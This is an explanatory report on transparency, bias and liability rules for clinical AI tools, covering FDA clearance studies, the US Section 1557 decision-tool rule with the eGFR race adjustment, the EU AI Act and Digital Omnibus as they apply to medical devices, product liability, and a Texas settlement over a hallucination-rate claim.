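*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries of 323 devices (47%) did not describe the study design, 368 (53%) omitted the size of the training sample, and 660 (96%) gave no demographic information. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial.

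Windecker and colleagues (2025) looked at 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those, 145 (29%) had results by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups. These findings are more favorable than those of Lin and colleagues, probably because the two teams counted different things, but in both studies most devices lacked the information a hospital would need to compare groups.

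Public information on test sites is also limited. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed 130 devices and found that 93 had no publicly reported multi-site evaluation. To show why multi-site evaluation matters, Wu and colleagues trained models on X-rays from one hospital system to detect collapsed lungs. The models performed worse on X-rays from other systems.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) suggests that guidance can improve disclosure a little. It scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, and the average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores rose by about 0.9 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

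As with the oximeters, a developer may have run a test that its public summary leaves out, but hospitals can't use unpublished results to compare products. The 2025 draft would address this by recommending that the public summary describe the size and source of the datasets, their patients' demographics, and how the developer kept the test data separate.

### Is an explanation owed at all?

The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that a practitioner should be able to follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to ask of a developer.

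London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors into using harmful treatments. London argues that careful testing justifies a treatment, and that the same standard should apply to software. He would require a developer to show that the model is accurate for a defined task in the relevant patients, and would discourage its use for anything else.

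Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, but direct their criticism more narrowly at methods meant to explain a complex model's output after the fact. A common one colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the result. If the coloured area covers part of a lung, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. People tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for, so the picture can create unearned confidence. On this view, developers could still use such methods to look for faults in their own models, but they would owe practitioners thorough validation, including tests on patients from elsewhere.

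Rudin (2019) agrees that these explanations are unreliable but draws the opposite lesson in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model, so any simple explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin would instead build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Her best-known example is a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require developers who sell a black box to report how well readable models did on the same task.

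The milder version seems reasonable for risk scores based on patient records. A developer can easily fit a points score to data it already has, and the buyer learns what the extra complexity achieves. This version is less useful for scans, where the inputs are millions of pixels and nobody can write the rules down, although Rudin's group has built image models that support a classification with similar training images. If the black box is clearly more accurate, London's argument applies, and refusing to use it would mean accepting more missed diagnoses to get an explanation.

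The fault in Optum's algorithm was its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. Neither readability nor validation would have been enough to expose this fault, because a readable model can still predict the wrong outcome, and a validation study can confirm that it predicts that outcome accurately.

US law currently requires FDA review of software that reads scans, but doesn't require the doctor to understand how it works. Software that reads records can be exempt from review if the doctor can follow its reasoning. London's argument is a reason to think this exemption gives explanation too much weight, since a doctor may find a recommendation easy to follow and still be misled by it. The FDA recommends that exempt software come with a description of its validation results, but it doesn't check those results before the product goes on sale, so the hospital has to check them.

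## The US ban on discrimination through decision tools

Civil rights law requires hospitals to do part of this checking. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the branch of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces the section, issued a rule applying the ban to the tools clinicians use to make decisions.

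Federal money includes grants and most payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) adds that HHS now counts Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' services. The rule therefore binds hospitals and practices that take these payments, as well as many health insurers.

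### Three duties for those who use the tools

The regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, has three short paragraphs, which CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces:

- (a) A covered organisation must not discriminate on any of the six grounds "through the use of patient care decision support tools".
- (b) It has an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics.
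- (c) For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use.

Paragraph (a) took effect on 5 July 2024. Organisations had another 300 days, until 1 May 2025, to comply with (b) and (c), according to eCFR's *Purpose and effective date*.

The rule covers decision tools whether or not they use AI or software. In its preamble, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (Federal Register, 2024), OCR gives examples ranging from AI models to a flowchart for deciding who gets scarce treatment in an emergency. The rule also covers software that insurers use to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, but not billing, scheduling or staffing software that is unrelated to clinical decisions. In *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, welcomes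 the rule but says this limit leaves out many tools used in health care.

All three duties fall on whoever uses the tool in patient care. OCR contrasts this with HTI-1, the model card rule, which put its duties on developers. A hospital that builds its own model has the same duties as one that buys a model, but a developer has them only if Section 1557 covers the developer itself. Colorado placed a duty of care on developers too, but has since repealed it.

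### What counts as a reasonable effort

OCR judges each complaint on its facts. In deciding whether a hospital did enough to identify its tools, the office may consider:

1. the hospital's size and resources, since OCR expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice;
2. whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customised it;
3. whether the developer had told the hospital about the tool's inputs or its potential to discriminate;
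4. whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools, such as asking developers, reading journals and reviewing complaints.

A hospital doesn't have to obtain the data on which a developer trained its model. But if it has reason to believe that a tool uses one of the listed characteristics, or should know that the tool could discriminate, OCR says the hospital should consult public sources or ask the developer. A hospital might learn of a problem from a medical journal, a professional association, a government advisory or the news. For race, OCR cites an open database in which researchers have listed 39 risk calculators, six laboratory tests and 15 medicines with race-based adjustments or recommendations.

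Age and sex are more common inputs, so a complete list would include many ordinary risk scores. OCR doesn't expect the same effort for every tool. It calls race "highly suspect" as an input, but accepts that age is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. For a tool that uses age, a hospital's efforts under (c) may include showing that the evidence supports using it.

OCR suggests written policies, staff training and monitoring as ways to reduce risk but requires none of them. It also doesn't say how often a hospital must reassess a tool, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* points out. The rule doesn't set a performance measure or a maximum gap between groups.

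### The kidney equation

One of OCR's examples is a formula that doctors used for decades to judge how well a patient's kidneys work. It calculates eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), an estimate of how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors usually calculate eGFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. An equation published in 1999 also raised the result for Black patients, on the grounds that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons".

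Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception and trace the adjustment through later versions. The early equation raised Black patients' estimates by 21%. A later equation multiplied them by 1.159, an increase of about 16%.

In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same creatinine, age and sex, and the equation gives 18 for both before any adjustment for race. The white patient starts to build up waiting time. The Black patient's estimate becomes

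18 × 1.159 = 20.9

which is above the threshold. This patient's unadjusted estimate would have to fall to 20 ÷ 1.159, or 17.3, before the adjusted one reached 20. For someone losing two points of kidney function a year, that would mean waiting about 16 months longer to qualify.

In 2020 two US kidney organisations set up a task force to review the use of race. Some people thought dropping it would be an unscientific concession to racial justice campaigners. Others thought a yes-or-no race variable had no scientific merit because it ignored ancestry and social circumstances. The task force recommended removing race, and a race-free equation came out in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. From 27 July 2022, the national transplant network required centres to use race-free estimates when assessing candidates.

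This did not help Black patients who had joined the list late because of the old equation. In January 2023 the network gave transplant centres a year to review their lists and apply to backdate the waiting time of patients who should have qualified earlier. Obayemi and colleagues studied the results at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of 274 Black candidates, 109 gained time, 2.7 years on average and 21 at most. Another 104 gained none because the centre's records lacked the laboratory results needed to prove they had qualified earlier. Many of them may have had blood tests at other clinics whose records the centre couldn't see. Two single-centre studies elsewhere found that 26% and 54% of candidates had gained time.

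Obayemi and colleagues write that the backdating "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney, but the study didn't compare them with similar patients who gained no waiting time. Backdating also changes the order of the queue without adding kidneys. The study is therefore good evidence that some patients regained lost waiting time, but weaker evidence about survival.

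The old equation is an easy case under 92.210. The race term is visible in the formula, so (b) applies, and OCR says a hospital can comply with (c) by switching to the race-free version. But the rule didn't cause the correction, because the transplant network had required it two years before the rule took effect. The network also made centres look for patients who had already lost waiting time, whereas (c) addresses the risk from tools still in use.

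### Tools without a race input

Suppose a hospital uses a score to decide which patients get a call from a nurse after they go home. The score's only inputs are last year's medical bills, the number of past appointments and the distance to the hospital. If Black patients have had less care than equally ill white patients, the score will rank them lower and they will get fewer calls.

Paragraph (b) doesn't cover this tool because none of its inputs measures race or any other listed characteristic. OCR says that hospitals need not identify every tool with inputs that measure those characteristics indirectly. Since (c) covers only tools identified under (b), the hospital has no specific duty to reduce the risk of discrimination. The general prohibition in (a) still applies. OCR notes that Section 1557 bans discrimination by proxy, and advises caution with tools known to use indirect measures.

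The cost-predicting algorithm sold by Optum had no race input either, but it used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. That might not have helped, because the hospital could have recorded good clinical reasons for using age and sex without comparing how sick Black and white patients were at the same score. The wording of (c) could support a broader duty, because it refers to the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, not just from the listed input. But OCR's guidance mostly discusses mitigation in terms of the input.

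*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recommends examining all the variables in a tool and how each contributes to the outcome. OCR seems to have wanted something similar. Its examples of how hospitals can learn about discriminatory tools include research on pulse oximeters, which have no race input. But a hospital could comply fully with (b) without ever examining an oximeter. To find this kind of problem, it has to compare results between groups as well as check inputs.

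### Intent and effect

Whether (a) prohibits the nurse-call score depends on what "discriminate" means. The kidney equation treated patients differently because they were Black, and US courts generally regard an explicit racial classification as intentional discrimination, even if nobody meant any harm. The nurse-call score applies the same formula to everyone, and the hospital may have chosen it only because the data were easy to get. Unless challengers can show that the hospital intended to disadvantage Black patients, they would have to rely on disparate impact, meaning the score's effects alone.

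Section 1557 takes its grounds and enforcement methods from four older laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race. LeadingAge, an association of aging services providers, explains that the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI. Federal agencies could still enforce their own regulations against practices with discriminatory effects. The Justice Department abolished its regulations of this kind in December 2025, citing statutory and constitutional concerns (Federal Register, 2025). HHS did the same in July 2026, without inviting public comment.

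HHS argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that liability for effects had encouraged organisations to engage in "racial balancing". NHeLP, responding to the Justice Department's rule, said the change left "a profound enforcement gap" because patients and agencies would find it harder to identify and remedy discriminatory effects in health care. Both concerns apply to decision tools. A difference in a tool's results between groups can have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in how common a disease is, but developers rarely state an intention to discriminate, and most of the known failures could have happened without one.

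The July 2026 rule changed only the Title VI regulations and didn't settle whether Section 1557 itself covers disparate impact, especially for disability, where the section draws on a different law. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, describes a case in which people with HIV argued that an insurance plan harmed them disproportionately by making them get their medicines by post. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the law allows such a claim.

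For race, OCR is unlikely to bring a case based on effects alone. A 2025 presidential order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. This gives hospitals a reason not to look for racial gaps. If a hospital finds one and keeps using the tool unchanged, its own analysis could become evidence against it, although knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. Paragraphs (b) and (c) partly correct this incentive, because a hospital can breach them by failing to make reasonable efforts, whatever it intended, but they do so only for tools with a listed input.

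Correcting a gap can also create legal risk. When OCR was drafting the 2024 rule, some organisations worried that it might limit their efforts to reduce health disparities, as *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* recounts. OCR replied that they could use tools for this purpose as long as the use wasn't discriminatory. In July 2026 HHS removed a provision that had let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients to correct for a biased score could now face a complaint. Training the model on a better label and applying the same threshold to everyone would be safer.

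### Who can complain

Anyone can complain to OCR, on their own behalf or someone else's, according to HHS's *Filing a Complaint* (2015). OCR can also start a compliance review itself. Patients can sue over intentional discrimination, but they first have to find out that a tool affected their care.

The rule doesn't require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use or how the tools work. Many people who commented on the draft asked for this, but OCR declined, citing the cost, how often hospitals change tools, and the fact that hospitals often lack the information themselves. It did call disclosure a best practice. Hospital staff and outside researchers are better placed than any one patient to notice a gap between groups, and they can complain too.

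### The rule since 2024

In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, holding that HHS had exceeded its authority by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS listed the affected provisions in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Section 92.210 isn't among them, and HHS stated that the provisions the court left alone "remain in force". Sex is therefore still one of the characteristics hospitals must look for in their tools.

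HHS doesn't appear to have proposed changing 92.210 or announced any enforcement action under it. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology (ACR) told its members that the department's intentions had become less clear, because it had removed several compliance resources from its website and was reorganising. HHS has since used Section 1557 for other purposes. In September 2026 it announced its finding that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions (HHS, 2026).

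OCR has used the general ban against decision tools before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it investigated state guidelines for rationing treatment if hospitals ran short. Some put older or disabled people at a disadvantage without individual assessment. Six states revised their guidelines as a result. The guidelines were public, so advocates could read them and complain before a hospital had to use them. Few outsiders can do the same with a risk score inside a hospital's electronic records.

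### Answering for a model someone else built

Hospitals and doctors objected to 92.210 because they didn't design most of the tools they use and often can't see how those tools work. They told OCR that auditing every algorithm was infeasible, that the rule would force them to police their suppliers, and that the extra work would add to burnout. Some wanted developers to share the liability or bear all of it. Others asked for protection from liability when they used a tool as its developer intended.

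OCR refused to grant that protection. It held that each organisation is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not the developer is also liable. But it declined to impose strict liability, and it added paragraphs (b) and (c) partly to clarify what hospitals had to do. A hospital that asks sensible questions and acts on the answers can comply even if a tool has a fault it couldn't reasonably have found.

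This reply is fair for a large hospital, which can test a tool on its own patients and refuse to buy from a developer that won't disclose the inputs.

The reply is less convincing about hospitals' access to information. OCR expected HTI-1 to "work in tandem" with 92.210, since developers of certified records software would have to tell hospitals whether their models used race, sex or age. Developers will no longer have that duty after 28 December 2026, but hospitals will still have their duty under 92.210. OCR can take this into account, because one of its four factors is what the developer told the hospital. But patients could then have less protection whenever developers disclose less, even if everyone involved complies with the law.

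Small practices have the fewest options. For a practice that uses whatever scores come with its records software, a reasonable effort might mean checking the public database and asking the supplier in writing which inputs each score uses, though Section 92.210 doesn't oblige the supplier to answer.

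## The EU AI Act and medical devices

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require developers of most AI medical devices to tell hospitals how their products work and how well they perform. This obligation starts in August 2028, but a pending reform of medical device law could remove it before then.

An invented product helps show how the rules fit together. A company sells software that analyses chest X-rays and marks those that may show a lung tumour. A public hospital buys the software, and the hospital's radiologists see any marks when they open a scan.

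### Why the X-ray reader is high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies when the software is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

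The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is on the list. It sorts devices into classes by risk, and software that informs a diagnosis generally belongs in class IIa or higher. Developers can't certify such products themselves, because a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products, must first examine the evidence. The X-ray reader therefore meets both conditions. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI devices to meet them too, with exceptions such as certain class I products.

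The second way is to appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Most of these uses, such as recruitment and policing, are not medical, but the list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

A high-risk device has to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. Device law requires the developer to show with clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended, and to monitor it after sale. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, bias, human oversight and other matters specific to AI. The notified body checks these requirements as part of the device assessment, so the developer doesn't need a separate one. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* explains that one quality management system can also cover both laws.

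### The developer's duties

Article 10, which governs the data, requires the developer to set out, among other things, its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For example, a developer might label its training scans by searching radiologists' old reports for the word "tumour". This assumes that a patient had a tumour if and only if the report mentioned one. The assumption is wrong for every tumour a radiologist missed, and a model trained on those labels would learn to miss similar ones. Once the developer has written the assumption down, the notified body can challenge it.

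The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom hospitals will use the product. The data must take account of the setting where the product will be used. If all the scans came from university hospitals with new machines, the company would have trouble justifying sales to small clinics with old ones.

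The company then has to examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. Much of this also appears in the STANDING Together recommendations, which are voluntary. Like them, Article 10 sets no minimum number of patients and no maximum gap between groups.

Article 9, on risk management, partly makes up for this. Developers must test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This prevents them from trying five measures of fairness and reporting the one that looks best, though they can still choose a lenient one at the start. They must also consider whether the product is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which matters if they trained the model only on adults.

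Three more articles cover what the hospital receives:

- Article 13 requires instructions for use. They must state the product's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe, and how to interpret its output. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for specific groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the software. Users must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
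- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, resistance to errors and cybersecurity. The developer must declare the accuracy and the measures used in the instructions.

The company might state in the X-ray reader's instructions that the system finds 90% of tumours and wrongly marks 8% of healthy scans, with separate figures for women and men. The words "when appropriate" give the company some room to leave out the separate figures, but it would find it hard to argue that they were inappropriate if its own examination of bias had found a difference.

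### The hospital's duties

Article 26 applies to deployers, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, their main duties are to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. A hospital that controls the input data must also make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If the instructions exclude children, for example, the hospital shouldn't use the system on scans from the children's ward.

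Article 26 doesn't expressly require the hospital to test the product on its own patients before using it. Monitoring might eventually reveal that the X-ray reader misses more tumours than its instructions state, but only if somebody compares its output with later diagnoses. Experience with Epic's sepsis model suggests that a hospital should make this comparison before radiologists start relying on the reader's marks.

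Article 4, on staff training, already applies to AI systems of every risk level. It used to require developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably meet this weaker duty with a short course. The change will matter less for radiologists using the X-ray reader, because Article 26 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

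### Sensitive data for finding bias

Testing whether the X-ray reader works equally well for different ethnic groups requires data on patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data, along with health, religion, sexual orientation and a few others, and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so comparing the reader's accuracy for men and women raises fewer legal difficulties.

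The original AI Act created an exception for developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it. Hospitals that use high-risk systems can now rely on it, as can developers and deployers of other AI. Anyone who does so must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough to find and correct the bias.
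2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security measures protect them, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

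The use must also be "strictly necessary". Article 4a permits hospitals to look for bias but expressly doesn't oblige them to.

The fourth condition affects how a small group can be tested. If each of 20 hospitals has only 15 tumour patients from one minority, no hospital can measure the model's sensitivity for that group with any precision. Pooling the 300 records would solve the problem, but a hospital relying on Article 4a can't send its records to the developer. It could instead run the comparison itself and send only the totals, such as 11 tumours found out of 15. Adding up the totals gives the same estimate of sensitivity as pooling the records, but the developer can't look at the scans the model got wrong.

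Because of the fifth condition, a developer that has corrected a bias and deleted the ethnicity data would have to collect them again to check whether the next version brings the bias back. The exception also doesn't help a hospital that has never recorded its patients' ethnicity.

### Two patients with different rights

Three provisions of the AI Act deal directly with the people affected by a system, and none of them covers the X-ray reader.

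Under the full wording of Article 26(11), reproduced by activeMind.legal, deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people that they are subject to such a system if it makes or helps to make decisions about them. This duty is narrower than the European Commission's summary suggests. The summary says that deployers "must inform individuals subject to AI-assisted decisions", which sounds as if it covers every patient.

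Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They have to describe who will be affected, how those people might be harmed and what the organisation will do about it. According to VDE, a German technology association, the duty falls on public institutions, private ones that provide public services and, for certain uses, banks and insurers. This duty also applies only to Annex III systems.

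Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The 2026 amendments left the scope of all three unchanged. Their only change to Article 27 made it easier to reuse material from a data protection assessment.

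At a public hospital, software analyzes a patient's X-ray and does not flag it, and the radiologist agrees that it looks normal. In the same hospital's emergency department, a triage system gives another patient a low priority, and that patient waits six hours.

| | X-ray patient | Triage patient |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system is high-risk | Device assessed by a notified body | Listed in Annex III |
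| Duties start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, monitoring and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital must say that it uses AI | No | Yes |
| Fundamental rights assessment before use | No | Yes |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes, if the decision significantly affected the patient |

If a patient has an X-ray and turns out to have a tumour, the AI Act gives them no right to learn that software read the scan. They may have such a right under data protection law or their country's law on patients' rights.

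The distinction has some logic. Triage is a form of rationing, so someone placed lower in the queue has reason to ask why. Device law already regulates the safety of software that reads X-rays. But a missed tumour can do far more harm than a six-hour wait and is harder for the patient to notice.

The boundary may also be hard to draw. If the hospital used the X-ray reader to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, a patient could argue that it had become a triage system. Some triage systems are also medical devices. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that these go through the device assessment, but they remain Annex III systems, so patients keep the additional rights.

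A developer can avoid high-risk status under Annex III by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption isn't available for systems that profile people. Since the EU's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's health from their personal data, most triage scores probably don't qualify.

### The 2026 delay

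The Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start dates to the completion of technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into testable steps. Many of these standards weren't ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

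Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Cooley reports that the text took effect on 27 July 2026.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude features that only add convenience or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone. This might help the maker of a scanner with an AI scheduling feature, but not the maker of the X-ray reader, which is a medical device in its own right.

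Some devices may never have to comply, because the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when the rules start unless its design later changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus explains that one unit is enough, so if the company lawfully sells a single copy of the X-ray reader before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. The hospitals that buy it are also exempt from Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The public hospital in the example may count as a public authority, but a private hospital wouldn't.

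This exemption could discourage improvements. If the company discovers that its model misses more tumours in women than in men, it might want to retrain the model on a better dataset. If retraining counts as a significant change, the company would have to meet every high-risk requirement at once, whereas it would face no new obligations under the AI Act if it left the model alone. Device law would still require it to deal with a known safety problem.

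### The dispute over double regulation

Device makers wanted more than a delay. MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, says in its *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that it has long argued for putting any AI requirements into device law. BVMed, its German counterpart, argues that device law already sets strict requirements for safety, quality and performance, with outside assessment and monitoring after sale. A second law could duplicate work and create conflicting obligations.

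In March 2026 Parliament sided with the industry by backing an amendment, described in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, that would have moved medical device law from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act applies directly to products under Section A laws. Almost none of it applies directly to products under Section B laws, so the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the law for each type of product. Negotiations with the Council broke down in April, partly over this question, and the agreement reached in May moved only machinery to Section B, leaving medical devices in Section A.

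Testing organisations had opposed the move. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them. The other, on machinery, covered only a few aspects. The analysis argues that removing products from the AI Act would therefore amount to deregulation. The TÜV companies behind it earn fees by assessing products, so they have an interest in the outcome, as the manufacturers do.

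Medical device law and the AI Act both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and incident reporting, and a small company could waste a lot of time working out whether one document satisfies both. But device law has no equivalent to the AI Act's Article 10 duty to examine training data for bias. A company could produce sound clinical evidence that its X-ray reader works on average without comparing how well it works for different groups of patients.

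As a compromise, the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law and similar laws already give equal or better protection, and to limit the overlapping AI Act requirements accordingly. The Commission may limit them only if overall protection doesn't fall. This power covers most of the developer's duties but not the hospital's duties under Article 26, which will stay as they are.

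The larger question is open again because the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law in December 2025. DSV (2026), which represents German social insurers, calculates that the reform would change more than three-quarters of the articles in the Medical Device Regulation. E-HEALTH-COM (2026) reports that the proposal includes the same move to Section B that negotiators rejected in May. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that devices could leave the AI Act largely unnoticed during this reform. Parliament was due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

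If the move succeeds, the effect on patients will depend on how much of the AI Act is carried over into device law. Developers' duties could be transferred fairly easily, but hospitals' duties may be harder to place because device law mainly covers manufacturers. Under a literal reading of the rules for Section B, Article 4a would also no longer apply, so the reform would need to give developers another legal basis for using ethnicity data to test their devices.

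### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act allows authorities to fine developers and hospitals but doesn't compensate injured patients. Patients can seek compensation under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. Under the 1985 directive, which still governs older products, it was uncertain whether software counted.

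Under the directive, a patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The developer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

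Suppose the X-ray reader misses a patient's tumour, and another hospital finds it 14 months later. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because the company said in the instructions that the software finds 90% of tumours, so the hospital knew it would miss one in ten. The patient has a much stronger case if the company's tests showed that the software finds only 70% of tumours in women, but the company left this out of the instructions.

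The patient can't know about those tests at the start. The directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
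- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Even after disclosure, a patient may be unable to explain why a complex model missed the tumour. If proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the harm, and the court must presume whichever the patient has shown to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the tumour was too small for any software or radiologist to detect.

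The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act. A company that never examined its training data for bias would breach Article 10, and a patient could probably use the breach to establish a defect. This won't be possible until August 2028, and it will never be possible for a model that is exempt because it was already on sale. Patients injured before that date would have to rely on device law or one of the other presumptions.

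The AI Act requires the hospital to keep logs for only six months, though other laws may require longer. In this example, the log showing what the software displayed to the radiologist could be deleted eight months before the patient learns of the tumour. A hospital that wants to reconstruct such cases should keep the logs for as long as it keeps the scans.

The directive applies to manufacturers and others who supply products, so national law still governs claims that a radiologist or hospital was careless. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. A hospital that builds its own model, or substantially modifies one it bought, can become a manufacturer under the directive and be liable without fault.

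## Generative AI: accuracy claims and tests for demographic bias

Under the EU directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective can consider the accuracy that the developer states in its instructions. In Texas, the state attorney general intervened because of an accuracy figure in a company's advertising. The company, Pieces Technologies of Dallas, sells generative AI (software that composes text) that reads hospital records and summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024).

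Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in the output, such as a mention of an operation the patient never had. In September 2024 the attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. His office had concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The announcement didn't give a corrected rate.

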